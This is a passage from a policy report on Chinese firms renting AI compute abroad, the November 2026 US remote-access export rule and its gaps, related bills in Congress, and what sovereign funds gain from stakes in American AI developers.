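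Tencent's lease from Oracle, at 100,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents, could match the 2026 output of Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, if that output falls toward the lower end of estimates. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s that year. That is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents if a B300, like a B200, counts as 2.5 H100s.

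Evidence on smuggling is better in one respect, because smuggling is a crime and investigators have documented some of it. In the largest case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others in March 2026 over $2.5 billion of servers sold to a South-East Asian company. They allege that a substantial part went on to China. The defendants have not been convicted, and according to Epoch AI, prosecutors specifically trace only $510 million worth of servers to China in the indictment.

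Epoch AI counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in public allegations of smuggling up to the end of 2025, including the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and combined the result with an estimate of sales on China's grey market. The central figure of 660,000 depends heavily on the detection rate, which Epoch AI could only place between 10 and 80 per cent.

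Trade statistics also suggest this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the servers had the same ratio of value to computing power as those in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these servers may also appear in the criminal cases, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

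On the central estimates, Chinese companies rented more compute than smugglers brought in, but the ranges overlap so much that the reverse could be true. Rented chips have a practical advantage because Nvidia does not service smuggled clusters.

Comparisons of Chinese and American companies' computing power often leave out smuggled chips and overseas rentals. Epoch AI excludes both from its totals for Chinese-owned compute, so those totals understate how much compute Chinese developers can use.

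### Training or serving users?

The biggest gap in the evidence is how much of the rented compute was used to train models and how much to answer users' questions. The split matters because only training gives developers a model they can keep after the lease ends.

Carnegie concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance "seem to have primarily relied" on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to train their most advanced models. Tencent's executives have said that the company would use its new compute first to train larger versions of its Hunyuan models, then to run them, and might later rent some of it to cloud customers. These statements suggest that training is a major use, but they give no proportions.

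ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use the rented pool for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. Latency is a good reason not to spread one training run across Malaysia, Indonesia and Norway, but it matters much less for a run inside a single data centre, which engineers can manage from China. A reader commenting on the article made a similar point and suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

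The size of individual clusters therefore matters more for training than the total. If ByteDance's planned 90,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia were all in one place, they could complete Heim and Egan's very large run of 10²⁶ operations in about 32 days, while the Norwegian cluster would need about 500 days. Tencent's 100,000 Oracle chips are spread over several data centres, and the number in each is not public.

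Chinese companies also have good reasons to rent chips for serving users. ByteDance has a huge audience outside China through TikTok, and replies arrive faster from a nearby data centre. For users in China, companies can use Nvidia's H20 chips, of which they bought about 1.5 million before April 2025. These count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents because their peak speed is low, but their fast memory makes them well suited to running models. A company with plenty of H20s in China would have reason to save its rented Blackwells for training.

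If Chinese renters divided their compute as OpenAI did in 2025, about half a million H100-equivalents would have gone to research and training. No public evidence shows whether they did. The cloud companies are in the best position to know, but none of the four major American providers would tell ChinaTalk even what share of their compute served Chinese companies.

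## What does the 2026 US rule on remote access change, and what does it leave open?

Many cloud companies now need a US licence to keep renting compute to their Chinese customers. The remote access rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applied at once and the public could comment afterwards, until 19 January 2027. BIS enforces the rule but, unusually, did not draft it, and announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026).

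### What now needs a licence

The rule controls chips according to how a data centre will use them, but it does not make renting them out an export. Under the new § 744.24 of the export regulations, a company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to or for a Chinese company. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without overturning it.

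A company counts as Chinese for this purpose if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary is therefore covered, while the Shanghai office of a German carmaker is not. The nationality of the engineers who log in does not matter.

The exporter must have this "knowledge", in the regulations' usual broad sense, at the time of the transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A seller therefore has a poor defence if it never asked who would use the chips.

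The rule requires a separate licence if a data centre buys chips for local customers and later seeks Chinese tenants. The owner or operator must apply for it, even if they took no part in the original sale. Morrison Foerster adds that companies cannot rely on the *de minimis* exemption, which frees many foreign-made goods from US control if they contain only a little American content. A server built abroad around a controlled chip therefore stays under the rule.

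Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That threat is strong for a cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker for an operator that has all the hardware it wants. The rule is not a ban, because BIS will review applications case by case.

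The rule requires no licence for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or product to show next, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. ByteDance is the most obvious beneficiary because TikTok depends on such a system. But the same chips can train a language model, and a provider that does not inspect its customer's work may find it hard to tell which kind of model is running.

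Exporters now need a separate licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. This applies even if no Chinese company will use the chips. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, provided that the exporter files reports (monthly, according to Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption doesn't extend to § 744.24, so Oracle can use it to send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia, but still needs a licence if Tencent will be using enough of them.

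Under these rules, Aivres would have needed permission to sell INF Tech's servers to Indosat on two grounds: Indosat is an Indonesian company, and Aivres knew that the tenant was Chinese.

### How much compute is "significant"?

The threshold is more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

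Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 36,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s.

That is fewer than five of the 32 racks in Jakarta.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows what a customer could do just below the limit. Its developer published a figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours for the training run, on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections. On 758 such chips the run would take

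2,788,000 ÷ 758 ÷ 24 ≈ 153 days.

So in about five months, a tenant could train a model that was among the best openly available two years ago, and its provider would not need a licence under § 744.24. The published figure excludes the experiments before the final run, which would need more time or more chips.

A cluster of 758 H100s is too small for frontier training. Heim and Egan's run of 10²⁶ operations needed 48,000 H100s for 60 days, and would take 758 of them more than ten years. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That would take the smaller cluster more than 50 years, and newer models have probably used more operations.

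BIS therefore set its threshold far below what frontier training requires. Heim and Egan would have counted the total operations a customer performed, and INF Tech would have stayed under their limit for over a year. BIS counts computing capacity instead, so INF Tech exceeds the limit on its first day, whatever it does with the chips. The low threshold covers fine-tuning, research and running models for users as well as big training runs, but it also leads to more licence applications.

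The larger known leases are far from the threshold. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes one of them, Tencent's $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s. The table uses the B200's TPP for every Blackwell chip.

| Tenant and place | Chips | Multiple of the threshold | Country licence for new chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwells | 7 | Yes |
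| ByteDance, Norway (Nscale) | 2,304 B200s | 7 | No |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 45 | No |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (Aolani Cloud) | About 36,000 Blackwells | 108 | Yes |
| Tencent, South-East Asia (Oracle) | About 100,000, model unknown | 132 to 300 | No, American provider |

An operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a cluster between two buildings, because the rule adds up the compute in "linked data centers", meaning sites connected closely enough to pool hardware, share work and hold copies of the same data as if they were one facility. The rule is less clear on how to count several small Chinese customers in one data centre, since BIS's introduction refers in one place to compute supplied to "companies" and in another to "an entity". A cautious operator would add all its Chinese customers together. Morrison Foerster expects companies to comment on both the threshold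 and the method of adding up compute.

### Where the control can fail

Data centres inside the United States are the clearest gap. The rule's text covers data centres "wherever located", but a licence is required only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. None of these takes place when Nvidia sells chips to an American company for a site in Texas. Under BIS's view of cloud computing, no export occurs when a customer in Shanghai logs in, either. Tan pointed out in May 2026 that even a sale to the American subsidiary of a foreign company falls outside BIS's authority if the chips stay in the United States. The new rule has not changed this. Two weeks after it took effect, Nanos, Patel and Sherman wrote in *No Red Flags* (2026) that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A Chinese customer could normally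 take the trained model home too, because the rule also deleted an unenforced control on model weights.

The older controls on military and weapons uses still apply in American data centres. The risk of US surveillance may deter some Chinese companies from using these data centres, but others may decide they are better than none.

A customer could also get around the rule by splitting its order between unrelated providers. It could rent 300 B200s in each of a dozen data centres, and no provider would know about the others. Replacing ByteDance's planned Malaysian deployment this way would take more than a hundred such contracts. Slow links between distant sites would also delay a large training run. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* reports that the technology for connecting distant data centres has improved but that connecting them remains difficult. Distance hardly matters for serving users, because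 each site can run its own copy of the model. Splitting orders therefore weakens the control on running models more than the control on frontier training.

Hidden ownership may be a bigger problem. The Chinese company that flew its training data to Malaysia in suitcases rented compute through a local firm with an offshore parent, as the data centre had suggested. On paper, neither the local firm nor its parent had its headquarters in China. The rule covers this arrangement because it extends to indirect access and to compute supplied "for" a Chinese company, but someone has to discover the arrangement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) raises the same concern about licensed chip sales to China, where shell companies can hide who benefits from the hardware.

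A company with Chinese ties can also fall outside the parent-company test without deceiving anyone. A Chinese investor with a large minority stake is not necessarily an ultimate parent. A start-up that really had moved its headquarters to Singapore and had no parent in China would not count as Chinese under the test either.

The rule does not cover chips made without American technology, but few chips count as such under the foreign direct product rule. Huawei's are the main alternative, and BIS warned in May 2025 that using its Ascend chips anywhere might breach US law because of how they were probably made. Tan describes a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips available for export. For now, a data centre in Malaysia could not easily replace tens of thousands of Blackwells with Chinese chips, though that could change as Chinese production grows.

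All of this is a lot of work for BIS, a small agency. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS was already stretched by its work on hardware, according to Tan. Shipments leave customs records, but to check a tenant, officials need contracts, ownership records and usage logs from private companies in other countries. They must also interpret a text that other departments wrote. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

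### Objections from industry and host countries

Cloud companies complain about the cost of investigating their customers' owners and the revenue they lose from customers they turn away. Tan also reports a worry that foreign data centres will switch to Chinese hardware to avoid the paperwork. The shortage of exportable Chinese chips makes that unlikely in the next year or so, but the risk grows as the shortage eases. The risk matters most in South-East Asia, where forecasters expect the market for leased data-centre space to grow 42 per cent faster than elsewhere over the next five to seven years.

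The industry has also objected to how Washington makes such rules. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's association, complained that the government had not formally consulted companies on the AI Diffusion Rule and that the rule was "uninformed by accurate data". The 2026 rule also took effect before the comment period. Its defenders can answer that it is much narrower, because it adds only five countries, while the Diffusion Rule would have required licences worldwide. They can also argue that a long public warning would have given Chinese companies time to stock up on compute.

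Cautious suppliers are restricting Chinese access more than the rule requires. Stan (2026), citing CNBC, reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that Nvidia's sellers have told smaller cloud companies they will not supply chips if *any* capacity goes to Chinese firms. The rule lets such a company rent several hundred chips to a Chinese customer without the new end-use licence, but that permission is of little use if its suppliers then refuse to deal with it. BIS could reduce the problem by publishing guidance and granting some licences quickly, though officials who want less Chinese access may be content with the effect.

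Host governments have a different grievance, because their data centres lose customers and the United States extends its authority over infrastructure on their soil. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. The United States can argue that it may set conditions on the chips it supplies, but the exemption for American companies gives it a commercial advantage that has little to do with security. Indosat needs a licence to put new chips in Jakarta, while an American competitor there does not if it has no large Chinese tenant.

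So far Malaysia has cooperated, at least on the companies Washington has blacklisted. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia advised data centre operators not to host or serve Megaspeed and the six other companies added to the Entity List in November. The advice covers only those seven companies, so it doesn't show that Malaysia will help look for hidden Chinese tenants elsewhere.

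Some critics accept the rule's aim but dispute its timing. Their argument, which Tan set out before the rule, is that the United States can cut off cloud access only once, so it should save the measure for when Chinese AI becomes more threatening. China would respond, they argue, by speeding up its own chip production, and it could retaliate. In 2025, after Washington extended export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, partly in response to tariffs. China still controls 93 per cent of the world's magnet manufacturing. Supporters reply that Chinese companies would value licensed chips more if they could not rent better ones, which would give Washington more to bargain with. Case-by-case review preserves some of that leverage, since officials can trade approvals for concessions. But Beijing's reluctance to let in the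 H200s suggests that it would not concede much for them.

Another argument for leaving cloud access open is that American intelligence agencies may learn about Chinese AI from the providers. This would work only if US surveillance law reaches the providers and they can see what their customers are doing. The Indonesian company that INF Tech rented from may not meet those conditions. The argument therefore supports an exemption for closely supervised American clouds more than it supports unrestricted rental everywhere.

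### The bills in Congress and customer checks

The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap for data centres inside the United States. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. On 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill among legislation "on the way". If the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress convenes in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

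Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would give BIS authority to regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. The bill would not itself require anyone to get a licence; BIS would have to write the rules. The power would extend to a customer in Shanghai using chips in Texas, because the remote access itself would be subject to control. The bill would also give § 744.24 a stronger legal basis. BIS now has to base its control of a rental on the export or transfer of a chip, which is awkward when the chip arrived years ago.

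The two chambers' texts cover different services. The Senate bill, S. 3519, covers only "infrastructure as a service", in which the customer rents machines and installs its own software. A company could instead use "platform as a service", in which the provider manages the machines and the training software and the customer supplies the data and the model. IAPS argues that the Senate's definition is too narrow because both services can train the same model on the same chips, and it recommends adding platform services, including managed services for training or running AI models. The criticism is convincing, because a provider could move a customer between the two with little change to the hardware.

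The House text, H.R. 2683, appears to go further and include finished software that customers use online, which could let BIS control access to American AI models as well as to chips. The Commerce Secretary has already told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. The letter relied on controls against military-intelligence uses, and IAPS could not determine whether it covered people who only used the models over the internet. A broad law would settle that question, but it would also give the government power over a lot of ordinary software. The Senate bill with IAPS's amendment would deal with rented compute without going that far.

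Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, relies on voluntary reporting. That would put little burden on honest providers and might give officials a better picture of the market. But it would not have exposed the Malaysian data centre that helped its customer appear local, and BIS most needs to hear about providers like that.

Customer checks could complement either a licensing rule or a new law. Heim and Egan proposed them in 2023 as an alternative to a general ban, and Chip Briefing reports that Michelle Nie, a visiting fellow at the think tank CNAS, has since called for them too. Tan suggests applying them strictly to organisations on the Entity List and their affiliates, with audits for customers above a compute threshold. He wants BIS to examine licence applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier-scale models. If that size were set at the 48,000 H100s in Heim and Egan's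 example, the limit would be about 63 times BIS's, and INF Tech would fall far below it. Officials would have fewer cases to study, but Chinese companies could rent a great deal of compute for research and for running models.

The 2026 rule already makes providers ask most of the questions that a customer-check scheme would require, but it provides no reliable way to verify the answers. Random inspections, penalties for providers that help disguise a tenant, and a shared register of real owners would help, but they need staff and cooperation from host governments.

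### The first three weeks

Suppliers and lenders reacted quickly. According to press reports cited by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not ship existing orders, and banks paused loans. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Delayed business may resume once licences arrive, so the figure does not measure lost compute.

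Moonshot AI, the Chinese start-up behind the Kimi models, has warned that losing overseas compute could lengthen its major release cycles from six months to more than a year. Z.AI, another Chinese start-up, has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. In late November, Reuters reported both the warning and the delay and attributed them to the restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

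The same Reuters story, which relies on four unnamed people, is the source for the budget changes. Tencent is considering moving up to half of what it spends on renting and buying Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, though only one source gave that figure. Alibaba and ByteDance are also redirecting part of their budgets. None of the three has decided how much to move, because they do not know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule. Chinese suppliers may not be able to fill the orders. The rule also tightened the conditions under which TSMC and Samsung can make advanced chips for Chinese designers, and TSMC has suspended some orders.

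Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule on 18 November, the day before it took effect, "It sets everyone back in China." The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Both spoke on the record, so their statements are easier to attribute than the leaked budgets, but they were predicting the rule's consequences.

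The unnamed sources may well be accurate about what their companies are discussing, but the companies also have motives to publicise those discussions. A warning of severe harm could help those who want a softer rule during the comment period, and a promise to buy Chinese chips will please Beijing. Other changes, independent of the rule, make its effect harder to isolate. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported ten days before the rule took effect that Nvidia had imposed a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners, and that rental capacity was already running short. American developers' safeguards against distillation, the copying of a model by training on its answers, may also have delayed some Chinese models.

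Z.AI's delay is the weakest evidence for the rule's effect, since a flagship model takes months to prepare and existing rentals could continue through the 90-day period. Moonshot's forecast is plausible for a company that depends heavily on rented chips, but because of its six-month cycle, nobody can test the forecast until well into 2027. The reports do support the narrower conclusion that within days suppliers became less willing to serve Chinese tenants, and that the largest Chinese companies began to plan for less foreign compute. How much foreign compute those companies lose will depend largely on the licences BIS grants and on what providers without a licence do after 17 February.

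## What does a sovereign fund gain from a stake in an AI company?

A sovereign fund is an investment fund that a state owns. The funds with the largest known stakes in American AI developers come from the Gulf and Singapore rather than China. They still matter to the chip controls because the Gulf states want their own AI industries, and some American officials fear that technology sent there could reach China. A fund's shares in a developer entitle it to part of the profits, but not to the model weights or an explanation of how the engineers produced them. The fund has to negotiate other rights to get anything technical.

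### What can come with the shares

The financial return can be very large. MGX is an AI investment firm that Abu Dhabi launched with the sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. It had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic at the end of the stock's first day of trading, according to Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. At the price Indosat paid for its servers in Jakarta, that would buy

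($20 billion ÷ $100 million) × 2,304 ≈ 460,000 Blackwell chips,

or about 1.15 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's estimate for everything that Chinese organisations rented abroad in early 2026 was slightly lower. But MGX would have to sell its shares to get the money, and a supplier would still need a US licence to ship the chips to Abu Dhabi. The profit could help pay for the ability to produce models, but it brings none of the skill, and Abu Dhabi already had plenty of money.

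Investors in private companies often negotiate information rights, which usually entitle them to regular accounts and budgets. These might show how much an AI developer spends on compute and how fast its sales are growing. A rival could use those figures for planning but not to train a model. The rights normally end when the company lists on a stock exchange, and US securities rules then restrict the company from giving selected shareholders important news before everyone else.

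A board seat brings more than a stake alone. A director votes, reads the board's papers and owes a legal duty to the company. An observer attends the meetings and usually reads the same papers, but cannot vote and in general owes the company only what the contract requires. Either might learn how large the next training run will be, or which line of research has failed. A competitor with that knowledge could skip some experiments, and so gain a little of the ability to produce AI models. Board papers rarely contain code, and board meetings don't require sharing model weights.

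Some investors also get vetoes over decisions such as selling the company or issuing a new class of shares. A veto does not transfer technology, but an investor could agree not to use it in exchange for something that does. A fund that might finance the next round also has informal influence. It can ask the developer to build a data centre in the fund's country, which would give local customers easier access to compute and models.

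### The known stakes

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made its voting arrangements public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class N shares with none. Class N holders are "primarily strategic business partners", so the sovereign funds probably hold Class A.

Those votes have little effect. A single Class F share, held by the seven co-founders' company, carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, so the founders can outvote all Class A shareholders combined. The general vote elects only three of the seven directors, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four.

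Take a fund with 3 per cent of Anthropic's stock, all in Class A. Amazon and Google together hold 28 per cent in Class N, which leaves at most 72 per cent in Class A. The fund's part of the general vote is then

3 ÷ 72 × 49.9 per cent ≈ 2.1 per cent,

or slightly more, because other suppliers hold Class N shares as well.

The amounts the funds invested are much less public than the voting rules. GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, has invested in Anthropic repeatedly. Anthropic (2025) listed it among the significant investors in a $13 billion round, and GIC (2026) announced in February that it had led a $30 billion round with the American firm Coatue. In May, GIC was one of six co-leaders of a $65 billion round, which included $15 billion that investors had committed earlier (GIC 2026). Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, joined that round, and so did the Qatar Investment Authority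 (QIA), as reported in Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. None of these announcements breaks the total down by investor.

Varghese reports that MGX invested in the other two developers, co-leading OpenAI's $122 billion round and joining xAI's $20 billion round. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, disclosed how much it invested in xAI. Investors in xAI became shareholders in SpaceX when the two companies merged in February 2026.

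| Fund and developer | Date | Amount | Share of the company | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala, Anthropic | March 2024 | About $500 million, bought from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX | Not public | Not public |
| GIC, Anthropic | September 2025 to May 2026 | Part of rounds of $13 billion, $30 billion and $65 billion | Not public; the whole rounds came to 7.1, 7.9 and 6.7 per cent | Probably Class A |
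| MGX, Anthropic | February to November 2026, after an earlier stake | Part of the $30 billion and $65 billion rounds and of the share offering | Roughly 1.4 to 2.4 per cent (estimate) | Probably Class A |
| QIA and Temasek, Anthropic | May 2026 | Part of the $65 billion round | Not public | Probably Class A |
| MGX, OpenAI | October 2024 to 2026 | Part of several rounds, the latest $122 billion | Not public | OpenAI's foundation appoints the board |
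| MGX and QIA, xAI | January 2026 | Part of the $20 billion round | Not public | Elon Musk holds most SpaceX votes |
| Humain, xAI | February 2026 | $3 billion | Not public | Elon Musk holds most SpaceX votes |

The estimate for MGX comes from its reported gain. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at the first day's close at just below $1.8 trillion, counting all shares that employees and others may still receive. If MGX had bought its whole stake at the February valuation of $380 billion, the stake would be worth

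$20 billion ÷ (1 − 380 ÷ 1,800) ≈ $25 billion,

or 1.4 per cent of the company. At the May valuation of $965 billion, the same sum gives $43 billion, or 2.4 per cent. The calculation ignores the new shares that Anthropic issued between the rounds, so the true figure may be higher. It would also be higher if MGX bought heavily in the offering itself, where the gain per share was small.

A stake of this size is therefore worth tens of billions of dollars and carries almost no say in how Anthropic is run.

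### When CFIUS can review a stake

CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investment for risks to national security, can examine any deal that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it. A dominant minority of the votes, a contract or a special share can confer that power. The rules exempt holdings of up to 10 per cent of the votes, but only if the investor is purely passive and does not intend to influence the company.

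In 2018 Congress extended the committee's authority to some investments without control. They must be in a business that deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. An AI developer could qualify because of its encryption software, its chip designs or the health information it holds about users. For such a business, CFIUS can review a stake of any size if the investor also gets one of these:

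- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, an observer seat, or the right to nominate someone to the board;
- a part in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares.

Financial accounts do not count as technical information. Apart from information about infrastructure, the definition covers only what someone would need to develop or make a "critical technology", a term that mostly refers to goods and know-how on the export control lists. The November 2026 rule deleted the control on model weights, so a private briefing on how to train a language model might fall outside the definition, although it could be worth far more to a competitor than an observer seat.

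Most investors can choose whether to notify CFIUS. An investor must notify it if a foreign state holds at least 49 per cent of the investor and the investor is acquiring at least 25 per cent of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses, and in many cases where the company's technology would need an export licence for the investor's country. CFIUS can review other deals, even after completion, and can attach conditions. The president can block a deal or order the investor to sell its stake.

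Investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from the rules on small stakes if they meet certain ownership tests, but Gulf funds are not. In February 2025, President Trump promised faster reviews for investors from allied and partner countries that keep their distance from American adversaries, and in May the Treasury announced a portal to collect information from them in advance. A faster review saves a fund time but doesn't give it more access to technology.

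Outside money has made it harder to know who is behind a sovereign fund's stake. Dina (2026) reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that MGX's first fund has raised close to $50 billion, relying for the first time on money from outside Abu Dhabi's own institutions. Reviewers may have to ask who the outside investors are and whether any of them has access to the information the fund receives.

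Suppose a fund wholly owned by a Gulf state buys 3 per cent of a frontier developer worth $1.8 trillion. It pays $54 billion for non-voting shares and receives only the accounts that every shareholder gets, so it learns nothing technical. CFIUS has no authority over this purchase, despite the price and the state ownership, because the fund gets neither control nor any of the rights on the list.

Now the developer adds an observer seat. The fund still has 3 per cent and no votes, but CFIUS can review the deal if the developer is one of the sensitive businesses. Unless the developer's technology would need an export licence for the fund's country, notification would probably remain voluntary, because the fund is far below 25 per cent of the votes. CFIUS could approve the seat on condition that the developer removes technical papers from the observer's file.

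Without that condition, the observer might read that a new training method had cut the compute needed for a model by a third. The paper would not explain how to reproduce the method, but a laboratory at home would know that it was worth looking for. G42, a founding partner of MGX, develops AI and could use such a hint. MGX also holds stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so each has a commercial reason to withhold technical information from it.

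### Has technical knowledge passed through a minority stake?

There seems to be no public record of a sovereign fund obtaining technical knowledge through its shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Neither Varghese's account of MGX's holdings nor Zinner's account of Anthropic's owners mentions a case. But both were writing about money and control, and a conversation after a board meeting would leave little trace. The voting structure is better evidence, because investors that cannot elect a director have few formal ways to demand technical information.

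American officials have acted against Gulf stakes in AI hardware companies. In November 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had forced Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, to sell its shares in Rain AI, a Californian chip start-up. The government published no evidence that Prosperity7 had learned anything. Cerebras, another Californian chip company, changed a share sale so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, and announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the investment. But G42 was also by far Cerebras's largest customer, and could learn more from working with Cerebras engineers on its own machines than from voting rights.

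At least one minority shareholder, Microsoft, has had access to technical knowledge. It owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. Under an agreement announced at the time, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models until 2032 and, for a shorter period, OpenAI's confidential methods for building them. Microsoft got this access through a licence, as part of a long partnership in which it supplied a great deal of compute. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission studied the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with AI developers, and found in January 2025 that such deals could give the cloud companies sensitive technical information.

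In early 2025 Google held roughly 14 per cent of Anthropic, with no voting rights, board seat or board observer, according to Allocations, a company that sells services to private investors. Whatever Google knew about Anthropic's workloads came from selling it compute rather than from its shares.

A sovereign fund could also ask for a technical licence, and a large investment might help it get one. Officials who looked only at the size of the stake and its voting rights would miss this. They would be more likely to find a capability transfer in the contracts that the fund or its sister companies sign around the time of the investment.

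### Leverage, and the case for Gulf money

An investor may not need formal rights to have influence if the company expects to need its money again. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised this problem in a July 2025 message to staff, which Wired obtained. He wrote that Anthropic planned to raise money in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and accepted that doing so would "enrich dictators". He called keeping bad people from ever benefiting "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He had earlier argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, and Anthropic had turned down Saudi money in 2024.

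Amodei estimated that the Middle East had more than $100 billion to invest and thought Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it. To limit the risk, he would accept only narrow, purely financial stakes, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*. Wired reports that he also recognized that the hope of money in later rounds would still give the funds some soft power, which might make it harder for Anthropic to refuse other requests.

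That worry was reasonable when Anthropic was a private company with enormous bills and few investors could commit several billion dollars at a time. It is less exposed now. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, against roughly $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September. Bloomberg reported orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer, so one fund's refusal to take part would have made little difference. But Anthropic's longer-term commitments come to about $900 billion, and it may have to raise money again when investors are less eager.

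Suppliers and lenders have stronger leverage than shareholders. Zinner describes how Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over when it can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent, though he found no sign that any of them had used those rights to apply pressure. A state that wanted influence over a developer would probably get more by owning a data centre the developer uses than by buying another 1 per cent of its stock.

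It is difficult to show that Gulf shareholders have influenced where developers build. OpenAI announced a data centre in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, seven months after MGX first invested in the company, but the emirate also offered land, power and money. MGX has not insisted on building at home, either. Varghese reports that MGX and its partners bought the American company Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it, and that MGX is planning a large site in France with the French developer Mistral.

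Supporters of Gulf investment argue that it binds these states to American technology. A fund with $20 billion of gains in Anthropic has a lot to lose from a break with the United States, and the money it invests in American companies is not available to Chinese laboratories. The faster CFIUS reviews are another incentive, because a fund has to keep its distance from China to qualify for them.

The argument has some force, but owning shares ties a fund only loosely to the United States. The fund can sell them once any restrictions after the listing expire, and it can own Chinese assets at the same time. Temasek has long kept a substantial part of its portfolio in China, and MGX co-owns TikTok's American business with ByteDance, in a deal that the US government supported. The United States has more leverage over the Gulf states through the chips they want to import, since each large shipment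 needs a licence.

Dependence could also affect the developers' politics. A company that hopes for Gulf money has a reason to keep quiet when US policymakers debate how many chips the Gulf should receive. Anthropic does not seem to have kept quiet about exports to China, at least. Amodei publicly attacked the sale of advanced chips to China in January 2026, after Qatar's fund had invested in the company.

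## Does American investment in Chinese AI carry expertise with it?

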